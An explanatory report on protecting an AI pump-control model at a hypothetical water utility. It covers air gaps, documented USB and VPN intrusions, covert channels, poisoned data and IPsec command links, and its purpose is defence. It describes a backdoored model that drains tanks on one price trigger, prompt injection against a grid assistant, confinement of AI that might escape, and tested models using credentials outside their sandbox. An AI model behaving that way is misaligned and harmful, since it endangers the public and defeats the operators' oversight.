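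5. **Keep a rollback copy.** Before installing, staff save the old model, its settings and its hash on storage that the new version cannot write to, and they practise restoring it. One person should be able to do this without approval. The US control catalogue on which Thiergart and colleagues build, NIST's SP 800-53, tells organisations to consider the danger of two-person rules when public safety needs an immediate response.

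These steps catch files altered in transit, ordinary malware and models that perform badly. They are much less likely to catch an attack inside the vendor. If an intruder changes the model before the vendor signs it, the signature will still be valid. A virus scanner will find nothing, because the harmful part is a pattern in millions of ordinary numbers. The model could behave well in all 103,680 test cases and drain the tanks only when the electricity price has one particular value. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting such content is an unsolved research problem. The utility therefore also needs the pump controllers to enforce limits regardless of what the model proposes.

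### What the SL5 standard asks for

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a much more dangerous opponent than a water utility normally plans for. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The opponent is an operation of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, and a state's infrastructure behind them. The draft is mainly intended for an AI company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI lab decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers among the people working on the project.

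The draft requires a network with no external connections. Within it, the systems that handle a protected model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) sit in separate "weight enclaves". Each enclave stays in one physical facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. AI-designed experiments run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

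Hardware also caps how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. At an outward limit of one megabit per second, for example, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. Any legitimate transfer that exceeds the limit has to go on encrypted physical media.

A utility can copy some of this by putting the model's server in its own network segment, allowing only signed software to run on it and removing its wireless hardware. The bandwidth cap would not help much, because it prevents theft only when the target is far larger than the outputs, and a pump-scheduling model may be small. The utility's main worry is a harmful output, and a setpoint that empties a tank is only a few bytes long, so it would fit under the cap.

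Under the draft, facilities on the wider SL5 network may connect to each other through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the link. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a state, even with several such devices. They also count a misaligned AI model, one that may try to sabotage work or copy itself out, as a kind of insider threat, but this version of the draft has no measures specifically against it.

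### Physical disconnection in the Guillotine proposal

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system for confining AI models that might try to escape. The system includes physical switches, which an administrator's console controls through dedicated wiring that the model cannot reach. In the mildest physical state, "offline", the system powers down the processors and reversibly disconnects the network and power cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again. "Immolation" destroys the equipment and the building systems around it by fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulse.

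Any three of the seven administrators can vote to tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five votes. The console and the machines that supervise the model exchange regular heartbeat messages, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline automatically.

Mickens and colleagues present a design but report no prototype, so they have no measurements of how reliably the switches would work or how often a lost heartbeat would shut the system down by mistake.

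Only the offline state makes sense for a waterworks. The voting rule can be scaled down so that one person may disconnect the AI, but two must agree to reconnect it. The heartbeat rule also suits the AI server, because the pumps return to their old schedule when the model is unavailable. It would be dangerous on the pump controllers, since anyone who could block the heartbeat could stop the water.

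### Receive-only broadcast

Srinivasan and Vasu propose getting data to an isolated AI without a network connection. Their terminal runs its model locally and receives encrypted data by satellite, television or radio broadcast, using a receiver that has no transmitting circuitry. It checks a signature on everything it receives before processing it. A person's phone shows the terminal an optical code containing the session key, and the terminal returns its results as a code on its screen. They built a prototype with a satellite receiver and a language model of about two billion parameters, but left performance measurements for later. They have a stake in the design because they have filed a provisional patent application on parts of it.

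Srinivasan and Vasu argue that a remote attacker has no way in, and that the remaining attack surface is "bounded to line-of-sight physical presence". That conclusion depends partly on their definition of a remote attacker as someone who works through ordinary networks. They count anyone with a radio transmitter as a physical attacker, even though they accept that high-gain antennas can transmit from significant distances. The signature check should reject messages from such an attacker, but it would not stop them from jamming the signal.

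The signing key is the larger weakness. An attacker who steals it from the broadcaster can send malicious updates that the terminal will accept, without going near the terminal. Srinivasan and Vasu openly acknowledge this, but they classify it as a supply-chain threat and assume that the key is safe. One broadcast can also update thousands of terminals, so a stolen key could compromise all of them at once. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the design eliminates fleet-wide compromise.

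So harmful content can still arrive, even without a stolen key. The receiver has to decode the radio signal and assemble the data before it can check a signature, so anyone who can transmit could exploit a flaw in that code. The signature also shows only who sent a message. If the broadcaster passes on a false electricity price, the price arrives with a valid signature. Recovery is also slow, because the terminal cannot check whether the operator has revoked a key and has to wait for the next broadcast. It also cannot confirm to the operator that it received the instruction.

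Their argument about office networks is much stronger. An intruder who has taken over every computer in the building still has no path to a machine without a network interface, and anyone can verify that the interface is missing by looking at the machine. An AI control system loses this isolation when the model sends its own commands. The prototype shows its answers on a screen, but the utility's model has to send commands to 12 pump controllers, and connecting it to them puts it back on a network.

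Broadcast could still replace the drive for updates. Srinivasan and Vasu estimate that a one-gigabyte model would take about two and a half minutes to deliver at typical broadcast rates, so a 35-gigabyte model would take about an hour and a half. The utility would still have to scan, test and approve each version, because the terminal's signature check covers only the start of the procedure.

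## How air gaps have been crossed

Staff at the hypothetical utility carry a drive into the control network about four times a year, whenever they install a new version of the model. Attackers have usually reached isolated networks through drives carried in this way. The security company ESET (2021) studied every publicly known set of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. It found 17, and all of them used USB drives to move data across the gap.

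That is strong evidence about the one kind of attack ESET counted, malware that secretly passes information between an isolated system and an attacker without a network. Its 17 cases leave out intruders who came in over a forgotten connection and employees who misused their own access. Some malware is probably missing too, because security companies discover much of it through reports that their products send back, and a product on an air-gapped machine cannot send any. For example, a tool called USBStealer existed by 2005, but researchers first described it publicly in 2014, according to SecurityWeek.

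### Malware on USB drives

Most of the 17 malware frameworks let the attacker work remotely. The attacker first infects an ordinary internet-connected computer, often through an email attachment. When someone plugs a drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. Someone then carries the drive to the isolated network, where the malware collects files, which leave on the same drive. About half of the frameworks could only send data out. The others could also bring instructions in, so the attacker could direct the malware, but each instruction had to wait until someone next carried a drive in.

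In 2008, someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from the US military's unclassified network to its classified one, and carried over a worm called agent.btz. Garamone (2010), in *Lynn*, quotes William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, as saying that until that year "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that it spread undetected on both kinds of network.

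The worm that infected Pentagon computers in 2008 was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). The Pentagon still took nearly 14 months to remove it. The head of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month. Nobody established whether any secrets got out.

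Some officers who worked on the clean-up doubted that a spy agency was responsible. If they were right, an ordinary worm got into secret networks by accident, which should worry a small utility more than a spy operation would. Simply turning off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a drive, or banning the drives, would probably have stopped it. The Pentagon banned them from November 2008 to February 2010.

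### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the closest precedent for an attack on an AI control system because it targeted physical equipment. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* reports that operatives brought it into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB device and that it destroyed centrifuges there. Many people believe the United States and Israel were behind it.

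According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Stuxnet's final goal was to change the code on PLCs so that the equipment worked as the attackers intended, and to hide the changes from the operators. The worm seems to have been very expensive to develop, because it included attacks on flaws unknown to the software makers, techniques for evading antivirus software, and the first known program for hiding changes on a PLC. Infected machines could also update one another directly, so a newer version could spread inside the plant without an internet connection.

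Turning off automatic start would not have kept Stuxnet out. Trend Micro's *STUXNET Malware Targets SCADA Systems* explains that the worm exploited a flaw in how Windows displays shortcut icons. Microsoft has patched that flaw, but ESET counted more than 10 critical flaws involving shortcut files over a decade. Isolated servers also need patches for these flaws, but receive them late.

An earlier version of Stuxnet did not need a Windows flaw. Symantec's report *Stuxnet 0.5* describes how this version infected project archives, the files in which engineers keep their programs for Siemens controllers. When someone plugged a drive into an infected computer, the worm infected any project archives on the drive. Engineers then spread the worm by sharing these archives. A rule allowing only work files to cross the gap would not have stopped it.

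This helps explain why Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) treats the emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and patches after Stuxnet as evidence of "a failure to understand how the attack actually worked". That criticism is too harsh in general, since patches and bans on removable drives do stop simpler malware, but it is fair to anyone who expects those measures to stop an attacker who has studied a particular plant.

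Comparing the code on each controller with a saved copy was the step most likely to have exposed Stuxnet. The worm hid its changes from the plant's usual engineering computer, so staff would have needed to run the check from a separate computer that had never opened the infected project files. The invented utility could run the same check on its 12 pump controllers, perhaps once a quarter, when the technician is already installing a model update.

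### GoldenJackal and later cases

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. In 2024 ESET described its attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, beginning in 2019, and on a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, the attack depended on someone carrying the same drive back and forth:

1. An infected computer with internet access put malware on the drive. ESET thinks the malware looked like a folder, so that someone would open it on the isolated computer.
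2. Back at the connected computer, the malware sent the attackers a description of the isolated machine and received programs to run on it.
3. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, those programs ran without anyone opening anything.

ESET did not find every component of the attack, and it inferred part of the attack sequence from GoldenJackal's later tools. The group built two separate toolsets for attacking isolated systems in five years, which ESET considers unusual given the skill required.

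The utility's update procedure has a weakness here because the dedicated drive it calls for still travels back and forth between the scanning computer and the model's server. A new write-once disc for each update would be better, provided it never leaves the control network. Malware could still arrive on the disc, but it could not use the disc to send out a description of the server that would help attackers tailor their next program.

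Attackers were still using removable drives to target air-gapped networks in December 2025, when the security firm Zscaler found a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes malware that hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so that opening what looks like a familiar file infects the next computer. Another component uses the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out. Park does not name an isolated network that the tools reached.

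The APT37 malware also brings its own copy of Ruby, a legitimate programming language, and uses it to run the harmful code. A scanner that looks for known malicious programs may not flag Ruby itself. Allowing only approved programs to run on the model's server would work better, because a pump scheduler doesn't need a USB speed tool, which is what the attackers labelled their copy of Ruby. Security.NL's *Malware besmet usb-sticks voor het infecteren van air-gapped systemen* suggests checking the detailed file view in Windows, which shows that the replaced files are shortcuts.

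The evidence for another recent case is weaker. IBM's *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, merilis backdoor Toneshell yang diperbarui* describes SnakeDisk, a USB worm found by researchers in August 2025 that runs only on computers in Thailand. Because the worm spreads through USB drives, IBM suggests that the attackers, a group aligned with China, may have wanted to reach isolated government systems. But the worm identifies Thai computers by their public internet address, which a fully isolated machine does not have.

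Malware can also arrive on a USB drive without anyone having targeted the victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon* describes a 2023 case in which an employee of a European healthcare institution shared a presentation with a colleague at a conference in Asia. The exchange infected the employee's USB drive, which carried Chinese espionage malware into the hospital's computers. The hospital's network was not air-gapped, but the drive would have infected an air-gapped network just as well.

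Buying more secure USB drives does not remove the danger. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* reports that an espionage group targeted a type of secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company, with features intended to meet the country's security guidelines. Staff who trusted these drives would have had less reason to check what was on them.

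### Networks that only seemed isolated

Attackers do not need a drive if the isolated network has a connection its owner has overlooked. In July 2026, for example, intruders got into US water utilities through cellular modems. Other connections are harder to see because they run through several machines.

In June 2026 the security firm Sygnia published an investigation of Velvet Ant, an espionage group linked to China. The group had spent nearly a decade inside the internal network of an unnamed organisation, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*. The affected part of the network had no direct internet connection. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that the intruders reached it in stages, starting from internet-connected systems.

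Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* describes how intruders took over a public web server and made it pass certain requests to an internal server. The internal server then logged in to a machine in the separated part of the network and ran a program there. Centrum.cz calls this an air gap, but there was a network connection through a couple of intermediate machines.

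Once inside, the intruders altered the software that checks passwords. Some versions accepted a secret password, and some also recorded the passwords that staff typed. The group also added its own login keys, which would have kept working even if staff had changed every password. Sygnia found nine variants of one altered component, which suggests the attacker had plenty of money and time. Centrum.cz cites a median of 122 days before victims discover spies in their networks.

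The lack of internet access also made the clean-up harder. The investigators could not download clean software onto the affected machines, and a faulty replacement could have locked the administrators out. They built a copy of the environment in a laboratory and rehearsed each step there first. A utility that isolates its AI should therefore keep clean installation copies of everything on the server inside the control network.

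An inventory that records only whether each machine connects to the internet would not have revealed this path. The operator has to trace which machines can connect to the isolated one, then which can connect to those, until the chain ends or reaches the internet. At the invented utility, the historian sends figures to the dashboard server, and managers open the dashboard on office computers that are also online, so only two machines stand between the historian and the internet. The outward diode makes this safe. If the utility had used a firewall rule instead, an intruder who took over the dashboard server and found a flaw in the firewall could have followed much the same route as Velvet Ant.

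Two systems can be connected without a cable between them. In July 2025 Sygnia reported that Fire Ant, another group it links to China, had broken into virtualisation software and reached systems that their owners had considered isolated. Virtualisation software lets one physical computer act as several. If the model's server and an office file server are virtual machines on the same computer, whoever controls the virtualisation software controls both, even if the network diagram shows them in separate zones. The model's server should therefore have a physical computer to itself.

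A laptop can also connect two networks. A contractor might plug a laptop into a pump controller in the morning and use it on hotel Wi-Fi in the evening, so that any malware it picks up at the hotel reaches the next controller. If the laptop's mobile data is on while it is plugged in, the controller may have a live path to the internet. The utility can avoid this by reserving one laptop for controller work, removing its wireless hardware, and requiring contractors to use it.

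Nobody can reliably say how many supposedly isolated sites have paths like these. Internet scans find exposed devices but do not show whether the owners thought those devices were offline. A scan would also have missed the network that Velvet Ant entered, because nothing in it was directly reachable from the internet.

Senior officials still commonly believe that isolation protects their networks. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* quoted the head of the Indian Air Force as saying, "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that." The air chief was warning that adversaries would turn to insiders instead, which is a reasonable concern, but the claim that air gaps prevent cyberattacks is close to what the Pentagon believed before 2008.

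### Sound, light, heat and radio

A computer with no network connection still gives off noise, heat, light and radio waves. The US military discovered in the Second World War that such emissions can leak secrets. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an instrument across the room reacted every time a military cipher machine scrambled a letter. Bell's engineers then picked up accidental emissions from a working army cipher centre about 80 feet (24 metres) away, across a street. Within a few hours they had recovered about three-quarters of its messages without touching the machines, according to Hindustan Times.

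In most modern experiments, researchers put malware on the isolated computer to make its hardware produce a signal that a nearby device can pick up. Many of these experiments come from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* mentions signals sent through fan noise and through radio emissions from USB connectors. Researchers from Ben-Gurion and Shamoon College also built malware that communicates through the infrared capabilities of surveillance cameras the attacker already controls. Security.NL also lists hard-disk noise, keyboard lights, magnetic fields and heat.

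These methods work only if malware is already on the isolated computer. It usually arrives on a drive, and an attacker who can get a drive in can often get data out on it too. This probably explains why ESET found no covert signal of this kind in any of the 17 cases. ESET acknowledges that people have claimed to see such attacks, but says that nobody has published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. Security.NL says that attackers as well as researchers have developed these methods, but gives no example. ESET's finding dates from 2021, but the GoldenJackal and APT37 tools described since then also relied on drives.

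The speed of a hidden signal limits what an attacker could steal with it. At one bit a second, a 16-character password, at 8 bits a character, would take about two minutes to send, and a 35-gigabyte model would take nearly 9,000 years. A slow signal therefore threatens passwords and cryptographic keys far more than it threatens the model.

A covert channel across the air gap would be of limited use for sabotage. Malware that can already change pump setpoints does not need to send anything out. An incoming signal could trigger it, but so could a date written into its code. The utility should keep phones, office computers and internet-connected cameras out of the room with the model's server, because that costs almost nothing. Shielding the room against radio leaks makes sense for an embassy, but a waterworks would get more protection from spending the money on handling drives more safely.

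### Harmful content in approved transfers

An air gap limits when data crosses and who carries it. The data is checked for known malware, a valid signature and the correct format, but a false number can pass all of these checks. This matters more for an AI model than for most software, because the data a model receives determines what it does.

The invented utility's model takes in four kinds of data, and the gap helps with some much more than others.

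| Input | How it reaches the model | What a false version could do | What the gap contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank levels and flows | From sensors inside the control network | Make the model empty or overfill a tank | Nothing, if the attacker is at a pumping station |
| Temperatures | In the daily feed of 48 numbers | Distort the demand forecast | Keeps out everything except the numbers |
| Electricity prices | In the same feed | Move pumping to expensive hours | Keeps out everything except the numbers |
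| New versions of the model | On a drive, about four times a year | Change the response to every other input | Gives staff time to test before installing |

A false tank level is more dangerous than a false price, which mostly wastes money because the model still controls the pumps to keep each tank within its limits. The model uses the tank level to check those limits. Suppose the lower limit is 1 metre, and evening demand lowers the water by half a metre an hour while the pumps are off. If someone makes the reading 1 metre too high, the model receives a reading of 2 metres when the tank holds 1, and it keeps the pumps off until electricity is cheaper. Two hours later the tank is empty, but the screen shows 1 metre.

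The readings in those two hours are believable and change at a believable rate. The operators see the same false level as the model, so the effect is similar to Stuxnet hiding its changes, but it requires no malware on the model's server. The attacker would need access to the sensor or its wiring, perhaps in an unlocked cabinet at a pumping station. A second sensor of a different type would reveal the problem, and limits in the pump controllers could help if they use that sensor.

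Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from. Thapa and colleagues count data sources, labelling and data-preparation software as parts of an AI model's supply chain. As with tampering inside the vendor, a valid signature on the finished model would not reveal the corruption.

Training the model inside the gap would not entirely solve this. Suppose the utility retrains its model on data from its own historian, and someone has been lowering one district's evening flow readings for several months. The new model will learn to expect little demand there, and its forecasts will match the recorded flows because both come from the same altered readings. To detect the tampering, staff would need an independent measurement, such as the total volume leaving the treatment works, which should roughly equal the sum of the district flows plus the usual leakage.

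Some harmful inputs attack the software that reads them. Srinivasan and Vasu give the example of a compression bomb, a small file that expands until it exhausts the computer's memory. The utility's update procedure checks the signature before anyone opens the file, so it would stop such a file from a stranger.

Prompt injection is harder to keep out if the AI is a language model that works from documents. In a power-grid scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a hypothetical assistant reads engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the layout of the grid, vendor advisories and internal procedures. An operator who put this assistant behind an air gap would still have to bring most of these documents in regularly. Even a ticket written inside the gap might contain text that an engineer copied from a supplier's email.

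In the scenario, other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the operator's attempt to contain the problem. Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators verify where each document came from and limit what the assistant may do. Verifying the origin would not catch an advisory that an intruder inserted into the vendor's own system, but the limits on the assistant would still apply.

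This scenario is an illustration and does not show how often such an attack would succeed. None of the breaches described above involved an AI model, so the argument for this risk rests on how the models work. The argument is still good, because Stuxnet 0.5 showed that attackers can use the files that engineers need to carry, and an AI system increases the number of such files.

An AI model could also try to get around its isolation without an attacker's help. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that recent models tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox sometimes used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The utility's pump scheduler only turns numbers into 12 setpoints, so it cannot search for credentials. If the utility replaced it with a general-purpose AI agent that could open files and run commands, staff would also have to check what the agent could reach from inside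 the air gap.

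## Setting up a separate command link

The invented utility has cut or narrowed every connection between its AI model and the outside world, but it now has to build a new one to send setpoints to the pump controllers at 12 pumping stations around the town. Unless it owns fibre to every station, it will have to rent a line or a cellular service from a phone company and send the commands through a tunnel.

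A control system that can be reached through a tunnel over a phone company's network no longer has an air gap. However hard the tunnel is to enter, the utility should treat it as a new entrance and ask who can reach it, what they would need to get in, and what they could do once inside. After the cuts, the feed of 48 numbers was the only inbound path. The tunnel adds a second one, which leads to the pumps.

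### How separate the link can be

The idea of an out-of-band link comes from network administration. In *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends giving administrators their own path to routers and switches, so that an infected office computer cannot interfere with the devices that run the network. A utility sending setpoints must also decide how far to separate its commands from other traffic. It already has an ordinary link that brings back flows and tank levels from each station, and the command link can share much or little of that link.

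| What is separate | What the two links still share | Likely way across |
|---|---|---|
| The login | Cables, switches and often the login server | A stolen password |
| The virtual network | Cables and switches | Control of a switch, or a mistake in its settings |
| The cable | Ducts, power supply and the cabinet at each end | A machine that someone has plugged into both |
| The carrier (phone company) | The cabinet at each end | A machine plugged into both, or another device on the carrier's network |

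A virtual network uses settings to divide one set of cables and switches into several networks. The NSA accepts this as a cheaper option but considers physical separation more secure, because a device on the ordinary network may capture commands that share its wires, or a switch may misdirect them. It recommends strong encryption to address these risks. Physical separation requires buying and maintaining a second set of equipment, which would be a noticeable burden for a utility with two technicians.

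The NSA also warns that designers often overlook the risk of letting a separate network use the same login server as the ordinary one. An intruder who takes over that server can move between the networks with valid credentials. The utility's command link therefore needs its own accounts, and office passwords should not open it.

*Enhanced visibility and hardening guidance for communications infrastructure*, guidance for phone companies from ASD's ACSC, adds that managed devices should not be able to connect to one another over the management network. At the utility, this means each station can exchange traffic only with the treatment works. Otherwise, someone who breaks into one cabinet can reach the other 11 stations over the link meant to protect them.

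A separate link can make a system easier to attack. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* describes a mistake it calls management bypass, in which designers put layers of defence around the ordinary traffic but connect the management port of every device to one switch. An attacker who reaches that switch can avoid those layers, so the command link needs at least as many barriers as the network that carries ordinary traffic.

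### What each step of the tunnel proves

The usual standard for a permanent tunnel between two sites is IPsec, which protects internet traffic packet by packet. *Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* (Kaufman, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) defines the protocol that the two ends use to set up the tunnel. At the utility, a gateway at the treatment works would make a separate tunnel to a small gateway in each station's cabinet. The model's server and the pump controllers would not need to be configured for IPsec.

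1. The gateways agree on a secret. In the first two messages, they settle which algorithms to use and exchange random numbers, called nonces, along with two Diffie–Hellman values. Diffie–Hellman is a method for reaching a shared secret over a line that other people can read. In a toy version, both sides start from the number 5 and keep only remainders after dividing by 23. One gateway picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The other picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The first then works out 19⁶ and the second 8¹⁵, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19, but cannot get from them to the secret when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A large quantum computer could, so this is the step that most needs post-quantum cryptography. The exchange proves nothing about who is at the other end. An attacker sitting between the gateways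 could carry out one exchange with each.

2. Each gateway proves its identity. In the next two messages, which are already encrypted, each gateway sends its name and proof that it knows the secret belonging to that name. The secret is either a private key, which it uses to make a digital signature, or a pre-shared key that staff put on both devices in advance. The proof covers the gateway's own first message and the other side's nonce. An attacker in the middle would have swapped the Diffie–Hellman values in those first messages, so the proofs would not match. Yesterday's proof is no use either, because the nonce has changed. This step shows that the device at the far end holds the right key now.

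3. The gateways make session keys. Each calculates them from the shared secret and the nonces, with different keys for each direction. The gateways replace these keys regularly, and can run a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange each time so that a stolen session key exposes only a short stretch of traffic. They also agree on which addresses and ports the tunnel will carry. The utility can use this to admit traffic between the model's server and one controller, and nothing else.

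4. The sender seals every packet. It uses the session key to compute a check value over the contents and a few other fields, and the receiver discards any packet whose value is wrong. This proves that someone with the session key sent the packet and that nobody altered it on the way.

5. The receiver rejects repeats. Every packet has a sequence number, which the check value also covers. Without this, an attacker could record a genuine command to run a pump at full speed and send it again at three in the morning, still correctly sealed.

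The last two protections depend on settings. The standard for sealing packets, *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, allows encryption without the integrity check, but Kent (2005) says there that this generally defends only against eavesdroppers. The receiver alone decides whether to reject repeated packets, and can do so only when the integrity check is on. The utility should check both settings on all 13 gateways.

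A delayed command can also get through. Packets may arrive out of order, so the receiver accepts any packet it has not seen before whose sequence number falls within a recent window, commonly 64 packets. If the tunnel carried only one setpoint packet every 15 minutes, the window would cover 16 hours, and someone in the carrier's network could hold back an evening command and release it the next morning. Replacing the session keys every hour cuts the possible delay to about an hour, but a time limit inside the command itself would be better.

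The utility should encrypt its commands unless it has its own fibre, because CISA wants encryption on anything that crosses a phone company's network. On its own fibre, the utility can send commands unencrypted. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) considers proof of origin and integrity more important than secrecy in most control networks, and IPsec can provide both without encryption. Unencrypted commands are also easier to monitor, since a security device can read them without holding any keys.

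If the gateways use certificates (documents that tie a name to a key) and one expires, they cannot authenticate each other the next time they have to, and the tunnel closes whether or not it encrypts. Someone therefore has to keep the 13 expiry dates in a calendar. Another of CISA's reasons for preferring signatures to encryption, that an expired certificate will not halt operations if messages stay readable, does not apply here.

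### A valid key in the wrong hands

The tunnel ends at the gateways. Perhaps a metre of ordinary cable connects the station gateway to the controller, and anyone who opens the cabinet can plug into it and send commands that no cryptography checks. At the other end, an intruder on the model's server can also send commands, because the gateway will seal whatever the server sends. The proof in step 2 therefore does not authenticate the person giving the command or the setpoint.

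Each station also needs its own key. If staff save time by installing the same pre-shared key on all 13 gateways, a thief who steals a gateway from a cabinet can pose as the treatment works to the other 11 stations. With separate keys, the thief can pose only as the station that was robbed, and staff can cancel its key without visiting the others.

The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid on 23 December 2015 shows that a valid login proves little about who is using it. The attackers had stolen staff passwords months earlier, after emailing infected documents. They logged in to the control networks of three regional electricity companies through the companies' VPNs, which did not require a second proof of identity. Then they opened circuit breakers with the operators' usual tools, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours.

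The attackers also damaged the devices that passed commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely and crews had to drive out. Meanwhile, they flooded the call centres with automated calls, which kept customers from reporting the outage. A utility that plans to run its pumps by hand as a fallback will coordinate its staff by phone, so it should have another way to reach them.

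On 29 April 2021, intruders entered the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They used an old, unused VPN account that was still active and needed only a password, which later turned up in a collection of leaked passwords. On 7 May the company found ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, on its business computers. It shut down the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it on 12 May. There is no public evidence that the intruders reached the pipeline's controls, but the company felt it had to stop because it could not tell how far they had got. This is a good argument for real separation between office and plant networks.

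### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, found that every wind and solar farm used one FortiGate device as both firewall and VPN gateway, with a login that was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Companies that run such sites often reuse passwords across several of them, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many sites.

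The farms often had virtual networks to keep their equipment apart, but these did not help because the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the separation. The attackers then damaged the controllers that the grid operator used to monitor and command the sites, in most cases by logging in with factory-set passwords and loading corrupted software. The farms kept generating power, but the grid operator lost contact with them.

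At the large heat and power plant, the attackers used the VPN's web portal, where some users had saved shortcuts to an intermediate machine along with their passwords. Anyone who got into the portal could reach that machine with a click. The attackers eventually launched a destructive program, but the plant's security software blocked it and the heat stayed on. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that analysts connect the campaign with a group linked to Russia.

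The attack on a second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 people, matters more to anyone planning a command link. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers got in over a separate carrier link of the kind a utility might choose for safety. The grid operator exchanged data with energy sites over a private cellular network. Devices on it had special SIM cards and were not directly reachable from the internet.

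The attackers had already entered a wind farm's VPN. From there they logged in to the farm's cellular router, which gave them access to the private network, and from 18 December they searched that network for other equipment. At the heat and power plant, they found a controller that still had the factory password on its administration page. Through it they reached the plant's control network, which they explored for a week. On the morning of 29 December they stopped the controllers, and a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Operators restored both before customers lost heat or power.

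The grid operator had required wind farms to exchange data with it over a simple serial connection, so that a break-in at a farm would be hard to use against the operator's network. The farm complied, but the router also had an ordinary network port for its administration page. No rule covered that port, and it was connected to a segment run by the firewall that the attackers controlled. This is almost exactly the management bypass that the NCSC described in 2019.

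CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use a private cellular network in this way. The attack was possible partly because the network let any device connect to any other. CERT Polska found that this setup is common in Poland, thinks it is widespread elsewhere, and recommends blocking connections between devices. An operator that cannot check how the carrier has set up the network should trust the network no more than the internet.

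For the utility, that means running the IPsec tunnel even over a "private" service and configuring each station's gateway to refuse all other traffic from the carrier's side, including requests for the gateway's own administration page. Changing the factory passwords would have prevented much of the damage in Poland at no cost. At sites where the operator's screen had a different administrator password from the usual one, the attackers tried and failed to crack it and left the machine undamaged.

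Staff at the second plant also misread the attack at first. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other incidents. At a utility with an AI controller, staff can similarly blame the model whenever a pump behaves oddly, instead of suspecting an attack.

### When the gateway itself is the weak point

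Stronger passwords do not protect a gateway if a software flaw lets attackers bypass the login. In September 2025, Cisco disclosed that attackers were combining two previously unknown flaws in its ASA firewalls, which many organisations use as VPN gateways. One flaw let them reach pages that should have required a login, and the other let them run their own programs. On some older models, they altered the start-up software so their access survived restarts and updates. On 25 September, CISA ordered US federal agencies to check their devices and disconnect models that Cisco no longer supported.

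An attacker who controls a gateway can use its keys and read whatever it decrypts, however strong the cryptography is. These flaws were in the web service that people use to log in from outside. A permanent tunnel between two sites does not need that service, so the utility should switch the service off on all 13 gateways. It should also replace the gateways before the manufacturer stops issuing updates. The NCSC asks for this at the edge of any control network, where nothing else protects the device.

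A utility with two technicians is probably better off with one gateway than with two different ones in series. In a 2019 paper, the NCSC argues against pairing firewalls this way, because the second adds cost and maintenance for little benefit, and one well-kept device is better than two neglected ones. The SL5 draft does pair encryption devices, but to defend against a state with years to spend, whereas the NCSC was writing about simple filters whose flaws tend to be in their administration pages. The utility's situation is closer to the one the NCSC was addressing.

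The separate path can also stop working. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a maintenance command to measure capacity on the network between its data centres, and accidentally disconnected all of them. A checking tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The company's out-of-band network, meant for such emergencies, was down too. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

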